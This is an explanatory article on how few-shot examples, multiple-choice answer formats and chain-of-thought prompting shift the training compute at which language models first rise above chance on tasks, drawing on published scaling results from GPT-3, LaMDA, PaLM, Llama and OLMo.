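# How prompting, few-shot examples and chain of thought change the training compute at which language models become able to do a task

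## What is an emergence threshold, and how are its position and width measured?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. For years the most dependable way to improve such a model was to make it bigger and train it on more text. Training compute depends on both. It is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, training compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Llama-2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its training compute is about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Training compute often differs by factors of thousands between the models being compared, so researchers plot it on a logarithmic axis and measure differences in orders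 of magnitude, or factors of ten.

A scaling curve plots accuracy on a task against the logarithm of training compute. Many scaling curves begin with a long flat stretch. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested the Delphi series of models, which range from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. Every model below 10^22 FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2%, so the curve was nearly flat for about three and a half orders of magnitude. The model at 10^23 FLOP scored 25.9%.

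The emergence threshold, or emergence point, is the training compute at which accuracy first rises clearly above the floor. The floor is the flat stretch of the accuracy curve, where models score no better than one that cannot do the task. It is 25% for multiple-choice questions with four options and close to zero when the model has to produce the answer itself.

### The 2022 definition

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) popularised the word "emergence" in this field. It called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, and added that nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a scaling curve, performance stays near random up to some critical scale and then climbs well above random. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025)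 describe this definition as the most used in the academic literature, but they favour a stricter test that also requires an identifiable mechanism inside the network.

One of the 2022 cases is an arithmetic task that mixes 3-digit addition and subtraction with 2-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then jumped at 2 × 10^22 FLOP (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models did not jump until 10^23 FLOP (68 billion parameters). The thresholds differed by a factor of five even though both model families took the same test, with two solved examples in the prompt.

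Another case is MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects from history to law. Versions of GPT-3 and of two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, did no better than guessing when trained with around 10^22 FLOP or less, but far better with 3 to 5 × 10^23.

Wei and colleagues wrote that the scale at which an ability appears "is not an immutable property of the ability", and that better data or training methods might lower it. For example, on 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language-model tests, the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models performed near random. Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model did better than chance on these tasks, with fewer parameters and less compute.

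The 2022 figures are also imprecise because there were so few models. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP scored no better than guessing and those trained with 3 × 10^23 scored well above that, so the rise could have begun anywhere in a range of one and a half orders of magnitude. Wei's later list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, has the same limitation. It sorts abilities by the model at which each one appeared, and 25 BIG-Bench tasks are listed under the largest PaLM. That model used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the next one down used 2.9 × 10^23, so each of those 25 thresholds is uncertain by nearly a factor of ten.

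Sparse sampling also makes a rise look more abrupt than it is. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, point out that with five models spread over many orders of magnitude, a smooth but steep S-curve can pass for a discontinuity. They plotted dozens of models on four of the tasks from the 2022 paper and found smooth curves. Their horizontal axis was not raw compute, though. Model families convert compute into ability at different rates, so they used each model's benchmark scores to work out how much compute a Llama-2 model would need to match it. With raw compute on the axis the fit was much worse. A threshold in FLOP is therefore most meaningful within one family of models. (Some of the abruptness may also come from all-or-nothing scoring, a possibility that Wei and colleagues had already raised.)

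### Fitting an S-shaped curve

To say how wide a rise is, one needs a formula for its shape. The usual choice is the logistic curve. With x for the base-10 logarithm of training compute,

accuracy = F + (M − F) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here F is the floor and M is the ceiling. The midpoint m is the value of x at which accuracy is halfway between them. The slope k sets how quickly accuracy rises per order of magnitude of compute.

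The transition width is the number of orders of magnitude over which the curve goes from 10% to 90% of its climb. The curve has completed a fraction p of its climb at x = m + ln(p/(1 − p))/k. The logarithm is ln 9 at p = 0.9 and −ln 9 at p = 0.1, so the width is 2 ln 9 / k, or about 4.4/k, regardless of the floor and ceiling.

Suppose an invented four-option test has a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 85%, a midpoint at 10^23 FLOP and k = 3. The width is 4.4/3, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of 29 in compute. Over that range, accuracy climbs from 31% at 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP to 79% at 5.4 × 10^23. The curve is steepest at the midpoint, where it gains k(M − F)/4 = 45 percentage points per order of magnitude. This slope depends on the ceiling, so a curve with a higher ceiling looks steeper even if its width is the same.

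A logistic curve never leaves its floor at a definite point, so the threshold has to be set by convention. In the example, accuracy at 10^22 FLOP is 27.8%, which is 2.8 points above guessing. The standard error on a test of 250 questions is also about 2.8 points, so a gain of that size can't be reliably distinguished from chance. With 10,000 questions the standard error falls below half a point, and the same model is clearly above chance. The compute at which a model first scores clearly above the floor therefore depends partly on the length of the test. The midpoint and width depend less on test length, as long as the data cover the whole rise.

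Often the data don't show where the curve will level off. The best Delphi model has reached 25.9% on GSM8K. If the curve eventually levels off at 50%, that model is already at the midpoint, but if it levels off at 100%, the midpoint lies beyond 10^23 FLOP. No measurement so far can distinguish these cases. When van Adrichem and colleagues fit individual curves against compute, they fix the floor at 0 and the ceiling at 1, which is reasonable, but any width from such a fit depends on that assumption. Fits to data from the floor alone are even less reliable. The two smallest Qwen2.5 models score near zero on AIME, a mathematics competition, and a logistic curve through those two points predicted nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%.

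The best evidence on whether the logistic shape is right comes from *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which used thousands of models that had received further training after their main training run. At each level of compute, the paper estimated the score that 98% of those models stay below, then checked the estimate on models released later. The logistic boundary missed its intended coverage by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 2.4 for a more flexible rising curve and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The extra flexibility therefore did not improve coverage, but the logistic curve's modest lead over the flat line suggests that these data would not reveal small errors in the shape.

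### Fitting a bent line

The alternative is cruder and aims only at the threshold. Accuracy stays at the floor up to an elbow and then rises in a straight line:

accuracy = r + a × max(0, x − c)

where r is the score from guessing, c is the elbow and a is the number of points gained per order of magnitude beyond it. Suppose r = 25%, a = 20 and the elbow is at 10^22 FLOP. A model at 10^21 FLOP scores 25%, a model at 3.2 × 10^22 (half an order of magnitude past the elbow) scores 35%, and a model at 10^23 scores 45%. The line has no ceiling and would pass 100% just short of 10^26 FLOP, so it has no transition width either.

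Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, fitted this form to publicly available models. Among those trained before November 2023, the elbow for MMLU fell at about 10^22 FLOP. The 2022 paper's figure for the same benchmark was thirty to fifty times higher, at 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Part of the difference arises because the two papers tested different model families. The rest arises because they define the threshold differently. The elbow estimates where scores begin to rise, whereas the 2022 figure is the training compute of the first tested models to score well above chance, so the two figures could differ even if the papers agreed on every model's score.

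*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also uses a bent line because the elbow gives an unambiguous point at which the rise begins. But it puts pretraining loss, the model's error at predicting text, on the horizontal axis instead of compute. Loss is the more precise measure because models of different sizes with the same loss perform about equally well on the tasks studied. However, an elbow measured in loss has to be converted before it can be compared with a threshold in FLOP.

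The two fits can be roughly reconciled. The tangent to a logistic curve at its midpoint, where the curve is steepest, meets the floor 2/k to the left of the midpoint. At that point the curve has completed about 12% of its climb. In the invented example that is 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, close to the 10% point at 1.9 × 10^22. An elbow fitted to real data will differ from this point, because its position depends on how many of the models are on the floor, on the slope or near the ceiling.

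### The ways of testing a model

An elicitation method is whatever someone does to a trained model to get its best answer, and each method produces its own scaling curve.

In direct answering, which older papers call standard prompting, the model answers without writing out any reasoning. Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples in the prompt before the question. Chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before its answer, either because the solved examples contain such reasoning or because the prompt asks for it. Few-shot prompting can be used with either style of answer, so a fair comparison requires stating which one was used. Ruan and colleagues, for instance, compared prompts with eight worked-out solutions against prompts whose examples lacked the reasoning.

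None of these changes the model's parameters, but instruction tuning and task fine-tuning do. Instruction tuning trains the model further on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that it can follow instructions for tasks it has not seen. Task fine-tuning trains it further on examples of the kind of task in the test, but not on the test questions. For MMLU, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 100,000 examples from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks.

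The extra training is usually small enough to ignore on a logarithmic axis. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed a range of such techniques and estimated that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. The horizontal axis of a scaling curve also leaves out the compute used to run the model, which they estimate chain of thought increases about tenfold per answer.

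The best-elicitation curve shows the highest accuracy that any known method achieves at each level of compute. The boundary that Zhang and colleagues estimated is a practical approximation to this curve. At 10^24 FLOP, the boundary is at 54% accuracy on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems.

### What a method can do to the curve

In the logistic formula, a method can change the midpoint, slope, floor or ceiling, and may well change several at once.

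Moving only the midpoint produces a parallel shift. In the invented example, if the midpoint moves from 10^23 to 10^22 FLOP, models reach each accuracy level with a tenth of the compute, and the width stays at 1.5 orders of magnitude.

If a method doubles the slope k from 3 to 6 without moving the midpoint, the width halves, but the 10% point rises from 1.9 × 10^22 to 4.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The method then hurts performance below the midpoint and improves it above. The compute at which a method starts to beat its baseline is called its crossover scale, and Wei and colleagues also call methods that have one "emergent".

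The floor can change for trivial reasons. Snell and colleagues saw the flat part of the curve rise after task fine-tuning and attributed most of the rise to superficial features of the training data. If accuracy is still measured against the old floor, this kind of gain can look like an earlier threshold. A higher ceiling matters mostly at the other end of the curve, where a model that had stopped improving under one method continues to improve under another.

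Davidson and colleagues proposed the compute-equivalent gain to compare methods across tasks. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain accuracy using a method, and a model without the method would need compute C′ to reach the same accuracy, the gain is C′/C. When accuracy is plotted against the logarithm of compute, the horizontal distance between the two models' curves at that accuracy is log10 of the gain. A gain of 5 is a distance of about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

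One number is enough to describe a parallel shift, because the distance between the curves is the same at every height, but when the slope changes, the gain depends on scale. With k doubled as above, the compute-equivalent gain is 3.2 for a model at 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, exactly 1 at the midpoint, and 0.32 at 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, where using the method is equivalent to losing about two thirds of the training compute. Davidson and colleagues calculate each gain at the scale used in the paper that introduced the method, and say that they do not try to quantify how it varies with scale. The distance has no meaning where both curves are at the floor, and C′ does not exist where a method raises accuracy above the baseline's ceiling.

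## How do few-shot examples and the answer format move the threshold?

Before asking a model to reason in writing, a tester has already chosen how many solved examples to put in the prompt and what form the answer must take. Either choice can shift the compute threshold by a large fraction of an order of magnitude, and on some tasks it determines whether accuracy rises above the floor at all.

### Zero, one and many examples

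The first systematic data come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models of 125 million to 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each, so training compute grew in proportion to size, from 2.25 × 10^20 to 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. They then ran each task with three kinds of prompt: a zero-shot prompt, which has an instruction and no examples; a one-shot prompt, which adds one solved example; and a few-shot prompt, which has as many examples as fit into the 2,048 tokens the model can process at once, usually 10 to 100.

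Two of their tasks show quite different results. One is adding two-digit numbers ("What is 48 plus 76?"). The other is undoing a rotation of the letters in a word, so that "lyinevitab" becomes "inevitably". The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the eight models.

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Addition, no examples | Addition, 1 example | Addition, 50 examples | Letters, no examples | Letters, 1 example | Letters, 100 examples |
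|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10^20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10^21 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 14.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^21 | 1.1 | 12.1 | 8.9 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 16.7 |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 2.5 | 19.6 | 11.9 | 1.4 | 9.4 | 21.9 |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 15.4 | 73.0 | 55.5 | 2.6 | 15.1 | 27.7 |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |

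A single example lowers the training compute needed for addition throughout the rise in accuracy. Straight-line interpolation between neighbouring models puts 50% accuracy at about 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP without examples and 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP with one, a reduction by a factor of about six. The factor is about three at 15% accuracy and about nine at 77%. If these estimates are right, the example also makes accuracy rise more steeply with compute. They are rough because OpenAI trained no model between 2.3 × 10^22 and 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, where much of the rise occurs.

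The three models between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters did worse with fifty examples than with one. At 13 billion the difference is 17.5 points on a test of 2,000 problems, far more than chance variation in the problems could produce, though a different draw of examples might narrow it. So nearly all of the benefit came from the first example. That fits the idea that the models could already add to some extent and the example mostly showed them what kind of answer to give. Brown and colleagues cautiously conclude that adaptation to the task matters for arithmetic, "or at the very least recognition of the task".

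The results on the letter task look more like actual learning from the prompt. At every model size, accuracy keeps improving as the number of examples rises from one to 100. Without examples, accuracy stays near zero at every size, so there is no threshold within the range tested. The smallest model with 100 examples beats the largest model with none, even though the largest had about 1,400 times the training compute. Brown and colleagues take this as a sign that the models pick up the task at test time, since such artificial puzzles are unlikely to appear in the training text.

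A zero-shot failure does not always mean that a model lacks the ability. Brown and colleagues call the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, because even a person may not know what the tester wants. For example, they note that a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash leaves open what the table should contain. Examples do not make every task possible, however. None of the eight models could restore words spelled backwards, and the largest scored 0.4% with 100 examples. One likely obstacle is that the models process text in chunks averaging about 0.7 of a word, so their input does not represent individual letters directly.

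### Why the gap grows, and when it closes

Brown and colleagues found that zero-shot accuracy, averaged over 42 benchmarks, rose steadily with model size and that few-shot accuracy rose faster. They suggested that larger models may be better at learning from examples. The widening gap is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the gap between two equally steep S-shaped curves also widens at first if one is shifted to the left of the other. It narrows again as the lower curve approaches maximum accuracy.

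On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions that the model must answer from memory, the benefit of few-shot examples first grew with model size and then shrank. Giving the model 64 examples instead of none raised its score by 2.8 points at 125 million parameters, 15.7 points at 13 billion and 6.9 points at 175 billion. Results only up to 13 billion parameters would have suggested that the benefit keeps growing with scale.

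Examples sometimes hurt small models, which is better evidence that scale changes what a model can do with them. On LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, fifteen examples lowered accuracy at three of the four sizes below 2.7 billion parameters, including a drop from 42.7% to 22.0% for the smallest model. From 2.7 billion parameters (4.8 × 10^21 FLOP) upwards, they raised accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points. If examples only shifted the curve of accuracy against compute to the left, they would help at every size. Few-shot prompting therefore has a crossover scale on this task.

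The crossover is harder to place on a set of 374 analogy questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam. Twenty examples raised the largest model's score from 53.7% to 65.2%. For the six models between the smallest and the largest, the examples changed the score by at most 3.5 points in either direction, which is within the noise for a test this short.

Examples can also lower a threshold enough for it to fall within the range of models tested. On the third and hardest round of ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, guessing scores about 33%. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 40.2% with examples and 34.5% without, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. The smaller models stayed near chance even with examples. The threshold on this test is therefore between 2.3 × 10^22 and 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP with examples, and beyond the largest GPT-3 without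 them.

### Word in Context

No prompt that Brown and colleagues tried worked on Word in Context. In this task, the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing scores 50%. The largest GPT-3 scored 49.4% on the official test set with 32 examples, and rewording the question in several ways did not raise the score.

Wei and colleagues used this as an example of how a flat curve can mislead. GPT-3 and Chinchilla scored at chance with one example, even at their largest sizes, which were trained with around 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Brown and colleagues had suspected that GPT-3 struggled because it reads text in one direction only, and had proposed a comparably large model that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM also reads in one direction, but its largest version, trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, scored above chance. The threshold is uncertain by nearly a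 factor of ten, as it is for the BIG-Bench tasks that this model was the first to do.

A model can learn the task with far less training compute than 10^24 FLOP. BERT-Large, a bidirectional model from 2018, scored 69.6% after being fine-tuned on it. Brown and colleagues put BERT-Large's training compute at about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, almost 5,000 times less than the largest PaLM's. The two models differ in both fine-tuning and architecture, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. It does show that the high threshold is specific to one kind of model prompted in one kind of way.

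Small gains on Word in Context can also mislead. With few-shot examples, GPT-3 scored about 55% on the 638 public development questions, which looks like a modest gain over chance, since the standard error is 2 points. Wei and colleagues discount the result because it did not hold on the official test set and did not seem to come from scale. The GPT-3 paper also reports a rerun of the development set, done as part of a check for leaked test questions. The rerun used a different random draw of examples and accuracy was 51.4%, so whether the model had crossed its threshold depended on which examples were in the prompt.

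### The choice of examples

Accuracy also depends on which examples are chosen and how the prompt is formatted. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, cites work in which these choices changed accuracy on a single task by as much as 80%. Most swings are smaller, but accuracy at the threshold is often only a few points above the floor, so even a modest swing can move the threshold from one model to the next.

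To remedy this, OLMES prescribes the same five hand-picked examples per task for every model. It balances the correct answers among them, so that a prompt does not contain, say, four questions with the answer A and one with B. Gu and colleagues chose five partly to save computation and partly because earlier analyses found little benefit from more. (The rotated-letter puzzles above are an exception, but ordinary benchmarks test things that models have met before.) *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the OLMo 2 models, follows the same standard, including its choice of examples. Fixing the prompt makes models comparable with one another, but the threshold still depends on the prompt, because another set of five examples could place it elsewhere.

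### Do emergent abilities exist without examples?

In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2023), Lu and colleagues concluded that emergent reasoning abilities depend on in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. They also concluded that instruction tuning improves scores without adding real reasoning. According to a summary by Berti and colleagues, Lu's team tested four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did only marginally better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, which tests memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests grammatical form rather than reasoning.

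Berti and colleagues object that the field has since advanced, citing later models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 96.4% on GSM8K, and OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on a set of graduate-level science questions. These scores show that the models of 2023 were far from a limit. But they don't test the claim, because that would require running the same models on the same tasks with and without examples. The later models also differ from the earlier ones in their further training and in how much they write before answering.

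The GPT-3 results contain a more direct counterexample to the strong claim that nothing emerges without examples. Without examples, accuracy on two-digit addition stays between 0.65% and 2.5% across six models and then climbs to 76.9%, which is the pattern that Wei and colleagues call emergent. But on most of the 22 tasks, removing the examples does move the threshold past the largest model that Lu and colleagues tested. A curve that is flat up to 3 × 10^23 FLOP may still rise later, as it did for Word in Context.

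More recent work provides a different kind of evidence for the weaker version. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Elhady and colleagues further trained Llama-2 7B, a mostly English model, on Basque. They trained one copy on Basque alone and another on a mix that included 20% English. The two became equally good at predicting Basque text, but on multiple-choice tests the copy trained with English gained eight points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never made a similar gain.

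To find out why, Elhady and colleagues built a set of symbolic puzzles, such as finding the largest number in a list, whose rules the model has to infer from examples alone. The Basque-only copy had lost nearly all of its ability to do this by step 2,000, while the mixed copy kept over 94%. The loss of in-context learning came before the missing jump, which is consistent with the first causing the second. But by step 1,000 the Basque-only copy's parameters had also moved about 15 times further from their starting point than the mixed copy's, so it may have lost other abilities too.

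None of these experiments measures how much few-shot examples help the strongest models of 2025 and 2026. The TriviaQA pattern suggests that examples should help less when a model already does well with the instruction alone, but this extrapolates from eight models trained in 2020.

### Two ways to ask a multiple-choice question

Few-shot examples show a model what kind of answer to give, and the answer format determines which outputs count as that answer. Multiple-choice tests have two common formats, which Gu and colleagues illustrate with a school question about which material makes up most of the Earth's core.

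In the letter-choice format, the prompt lists the options (A. basalt, B. iron, C. magma, D. quartz) and the model must predict the right letter, much as a person taking the test would choose one. In the cloze format, the prompt contains the question but no options. The tester inserts each option after the word "Answer:" and computes the probability the model assigns to it. The most probable option counts as the model's answer.

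Cloze scoring needs a correction for length, because every extra word lowers an answer's probability. Suppose a model gives "quartz" a log-probability of −6 and "molten iron and nickel" a log-probability of −11 (invented numbers). Quartz has the higher raw score, but dividing by the number of characters (6 and 22) changes the scores to −1.0 and −0.5, so the longer answer wins. Another correction divides the answer's probability after the question by its probability after only the word "Answer:", which removes the advantage of common phrases. The best correction varies by task. Gu and colleagues used the same correction for every model on each of ten benchmarks, and lost at most 1.1 points, on average, compared with picking the best one separately for each model.

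The cloze format suits a base model, which has been trained only to predict text, because the model just has to assign probabilities to a continuation. Letter choice is harder because the model must compare four options, keep track of which letter belongs to which, and produce a letter instead of the answer itself. Small models often fail at this by favouring the letter A whatever the question.

### What the format does to the curve

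Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared the formats on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They used both formats for MMLU, which is normally a letter-choice test, and for ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), which normally use cloze scoring. With letter choice, accuracy stays near 25% over a long range of compute and then rises sharply, whereas with cloze scoring it rises more smoothly and predictably from small scales.

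All-or-nothing scoring does not explain the sharp rise under letter choice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues replaced accuracy on MMLU with the Brier score, which gives partial credit by measuring how far the model's probabilities for the four options are from the correct answer. The models still improved sharply between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP. The team found the same result on ARC and HellaSwag after rewriting them as letter-choice tests. Berti and colleagues report that Du and colleagues (2024) also found jumps on MMLU under two partial-credit measures, in models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. On these benchmarks, then, changing the format smooths the curve more than changing the metric does.

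A simple model shows how a format can create a threshold. Suppose that a model can handle the letters on a fraction s of the questions and guesses on the rest. If it gets a fraction a right when it can handle the letters, its accuracy is

s × a + (1 − s) × 25%

If *a* is 45% and *s* is zero, the score is 25%, the same as for a model that knows nothing. If *s* is 0.1, the score is 27%, and if *s* is 1, it is 45%. Knowledge may grow gradually over several orders of magnitude of training compute, but the score rises above 25% only when *s* rises above zero. The position and width of the rise then depend on how models learn to use the letters.

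Differences between generations of models fit this account. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, at equal training compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones on MMLU by about 7 points. With cloze scoring, that gap was small and not statistically significant. On ARC and HellaSwag, which usually use the cloze format, newer models had a significant lead only when the format was changed to letter choice. The team infers that newer models are better at multiple-choice questions but do not necessarily know more. The likely reason is that their training text more often contains instructions and questions with answers. Fine-tuning all the models on such questions also removed the gap. The letter-choice threshold therefore depends on how much test-like text a model has seen, as well as on its compute.

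The simple model has one clear failure. Strong models score higher with letter choice than with cloze, which would be impossible if a were just the cloze score. Gu and colleagues collected published ARC-Challenge scores that show the two curves crossing.

| Model | Cloze, no examples | Cloze, 25 examples | Letter choice, 25 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 45.9% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| Llama-2 13B | 49.4% | 59.4% | 67.6% |
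| Llama-3 8B | not listed | 60.2% | 78.6% |

Llama-2 7B, trained with 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, scores the same under letter choice and cloze scoring. Llama-2 13B, trained with about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, scores 8 points higher under letter choice. So within this family and on this test, letter choice overtakes cloze scoring near 10^23 FLOP. Compute less than doubles between the two models, and scores rise by 14 points under letter choice and 6 under cloze scoring. The exact crossing point is uncertain because different organisations published the columns, and details of their prompts may differ. The 18-point lead for Llama-3 8B is too large for such differences to explain.

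Cloze scoring falls behind partly because the model never sees the alternatives, so it can't rule any of them out. Many questions make little sense without the options. For example, "which of the following materials" refers to a list that the cloze prompt leaves out. An option such as "none of the above" also has no meaning on its own.

Examples and format also interact. In the cloze columns, 25 examples raise the score of Llama-2 7B by 7 points and that of Llama-2 13B by 10. The 13B model's no-example cloze score and its letter-choice score differ by 18 points, but over half of that difference comes from the examples rather than the format.

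Which format to use depends on the purpose. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend cloze scoring for predicting large models from small ones, because these benchmarks are meant to test knowledge. Under OLMES, evaluators run both formats and keep the better score, which approximates the best-elicitation curve. The resulting curve follows the gentle cloze line at low compute and the steeper letter-choice line at high compute, so it has an early threshold and then a bend that neither format produces alone. The OLMo 2 team made an exception for MMLU and ran only letter choice, since all the models in its comparison scored much better with that format. By 2025, cloze scoring was unnecessary for models of that strength, but a scaling curve that includes small models still needs it.

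### The same facts in six formats

All of these comparisons are between different models, which differ in more than compute. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026, *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*) avoided this problem by following a single model, OLMo-3-7B, through 105 checkpoints saved during training. They tested 230 simple facts, such as the capital of France, in six formats. They counted a fact as known in a format when the average probability of the right answer exceeded 0.6 over ten wordings, after a correction for guessing. A format counted as having emerged when the model knew at least a quarter of the facts in it.

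| Format | What the model has to do | Emergence |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Continue "The capital city of France is" | step 70,000 |
| Fill in the blank | Supply the missing word | step 70,000 |
| Open question | Answer "What is the capital city of France?" | step 85,000 |
| Multiple choice | Pick the right one of four options | step 99,000 |
| Negated multiple choice | Pick which of two cities is not the capital | step 868,000 |
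| True or false | Judge a statement | after the main training stage |

If every step processes the same amount of text, training compute is proportional to the number of steps, so multiple choice needed 1.4 times as much compute as completion, and the negated form needed 12 times as much, or 1.1 orders of magnitude. The order agrees with the results of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, but the difference between completion and multiple choice is small and imprecise, because the saved versions were about 14,000 steps apart and only two of them separate these formats. Completion is also a stricter test than cloze scoring, since the model has to prefer "Paris" to every other word and not just to three other cities. Cloze scoring of the same facts would probably have shown an earlier rise.

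The delay for the negated form is too long to come from spacing, though the criterion may explain part of it. After the correction for guessing, a score of 0.6 corresponds to a raw probability of 0.6 in completion, 0.7 with four options and 0.8 with two. The negation itself is probably the bigger obstacle. A model that overlooks the word "not" will pick Paris, and the better it knows the capital of France, the more reliably it will do so. Knowing the fact therefore pushes the score below chance until the model learns to handle the negation.

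Elhelo and colleagues tested whether a language model that can use a format can also give, in that format, any fact it already knows in another. It should be able to if format is a single skill added to shared knowledge, as in the simple model above. In the 7B model, the fact was late or never appeared in 47.9% of the 1,031 combinations of fact and format they checked. In the larger OLMo-3.1-32B the share was 50.3%. The test is somewhat harsh, because a model that manages only a quarter of the facts in a format has hardly mastered it, and some delay would occur even if the knowledge were shared. Still, the 7B model's figure stayed near 50% when they moved the probability cut-off to 0.4 or 0.8.

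The failures also depended on the format in which the model first knew a fact. Facts that it first knew in completion appeared on time in the other formats in 62% to 94% of cases, compared with only 3% to 42% for facts that it first knew in one of the two multiple-choice formats. The second range excludes the true-or-false format, which emerged so late that most facts had time to catch up. So although multiple choice emerged later as a format, it requires less knowledge of each fact. For example, one question asks for the capital of France and lists Paris, Hanoi, Brasília and Sofia, and a model can pick Paris from that list long before it would produce the name without options.

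## Why did chain of thought at first help only above about 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP?

Few-shot examples can show a model how to work towards an answer, as well as what the answer should look like. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added written reasoning to the examples. This chain of thought made large models much more accurate on many tasks but made most small ones less accurate. The team placed the crossover at around 100 billion parameters. For grade-school math, the crossover in their results fell between about 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP of training compute, and it was different for other tasks.

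### Reading the crossover off the 2022 results

For math word problems, the team wrote eight solved examples by hand and prompted the model with them in two versions, with and without a few sentences of working. In the paper's illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answers 27 when the examples have no working, but when they include it, the model writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

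The team tested five model families: Google's LaMDA, PaLM and UL2, and OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex. The GPT-3 models were versions that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. The tasks were five sets of math word problems, five tests of commonsense reasoning and two symbolic puzzles. One puzzle was to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". The other was to say whether a coin is still heads up after several people have flipped it or left it alone.

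The table gives LaMDA's accuracy in percent on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier set of problems that still take several steps.

| LaMDA model | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, chain of thought | MultiArith, direct | MultiArith, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 420 million | 2.6 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| 2 billion | 3.6 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 | 8.7 | 32.4 |
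| 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.6 | 44.9 |

On GSM8K, chain of thought scores 1.6 points lower than prompting without it at 8 billion parameters (7 × 10^21 FLOP) and 2.5 points higher at 68 billion (1.3 × 10^23 FLOP). The test has 1,319 questions, and each difference is about two and a half standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain the change of sign. A straight line between the two differences reaches zero at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, but the crossover could be anywhere between the two models, a range of 1.3 orders of magnitude. The usual figure of 10^23 is the top of that range because it is the compute of the smallest tested model that benefited.

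The other families narrow the range a little. For GPT-3, chain of thought goes from hurting to helping between 1.2 × 10^22 and 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. For PaLM, the change comes between the 8-billion-parameter model and the 62-billion one, which used 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The smaller model used about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP if Google trained it on as much text as the larger ones. A single crossover between 3.7 × 10^22 and 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP would therefore fit all three families. The lower end is uncertain, because chain of thought reduced the small PaLM's score by only 0.8 points, which is within the noise.

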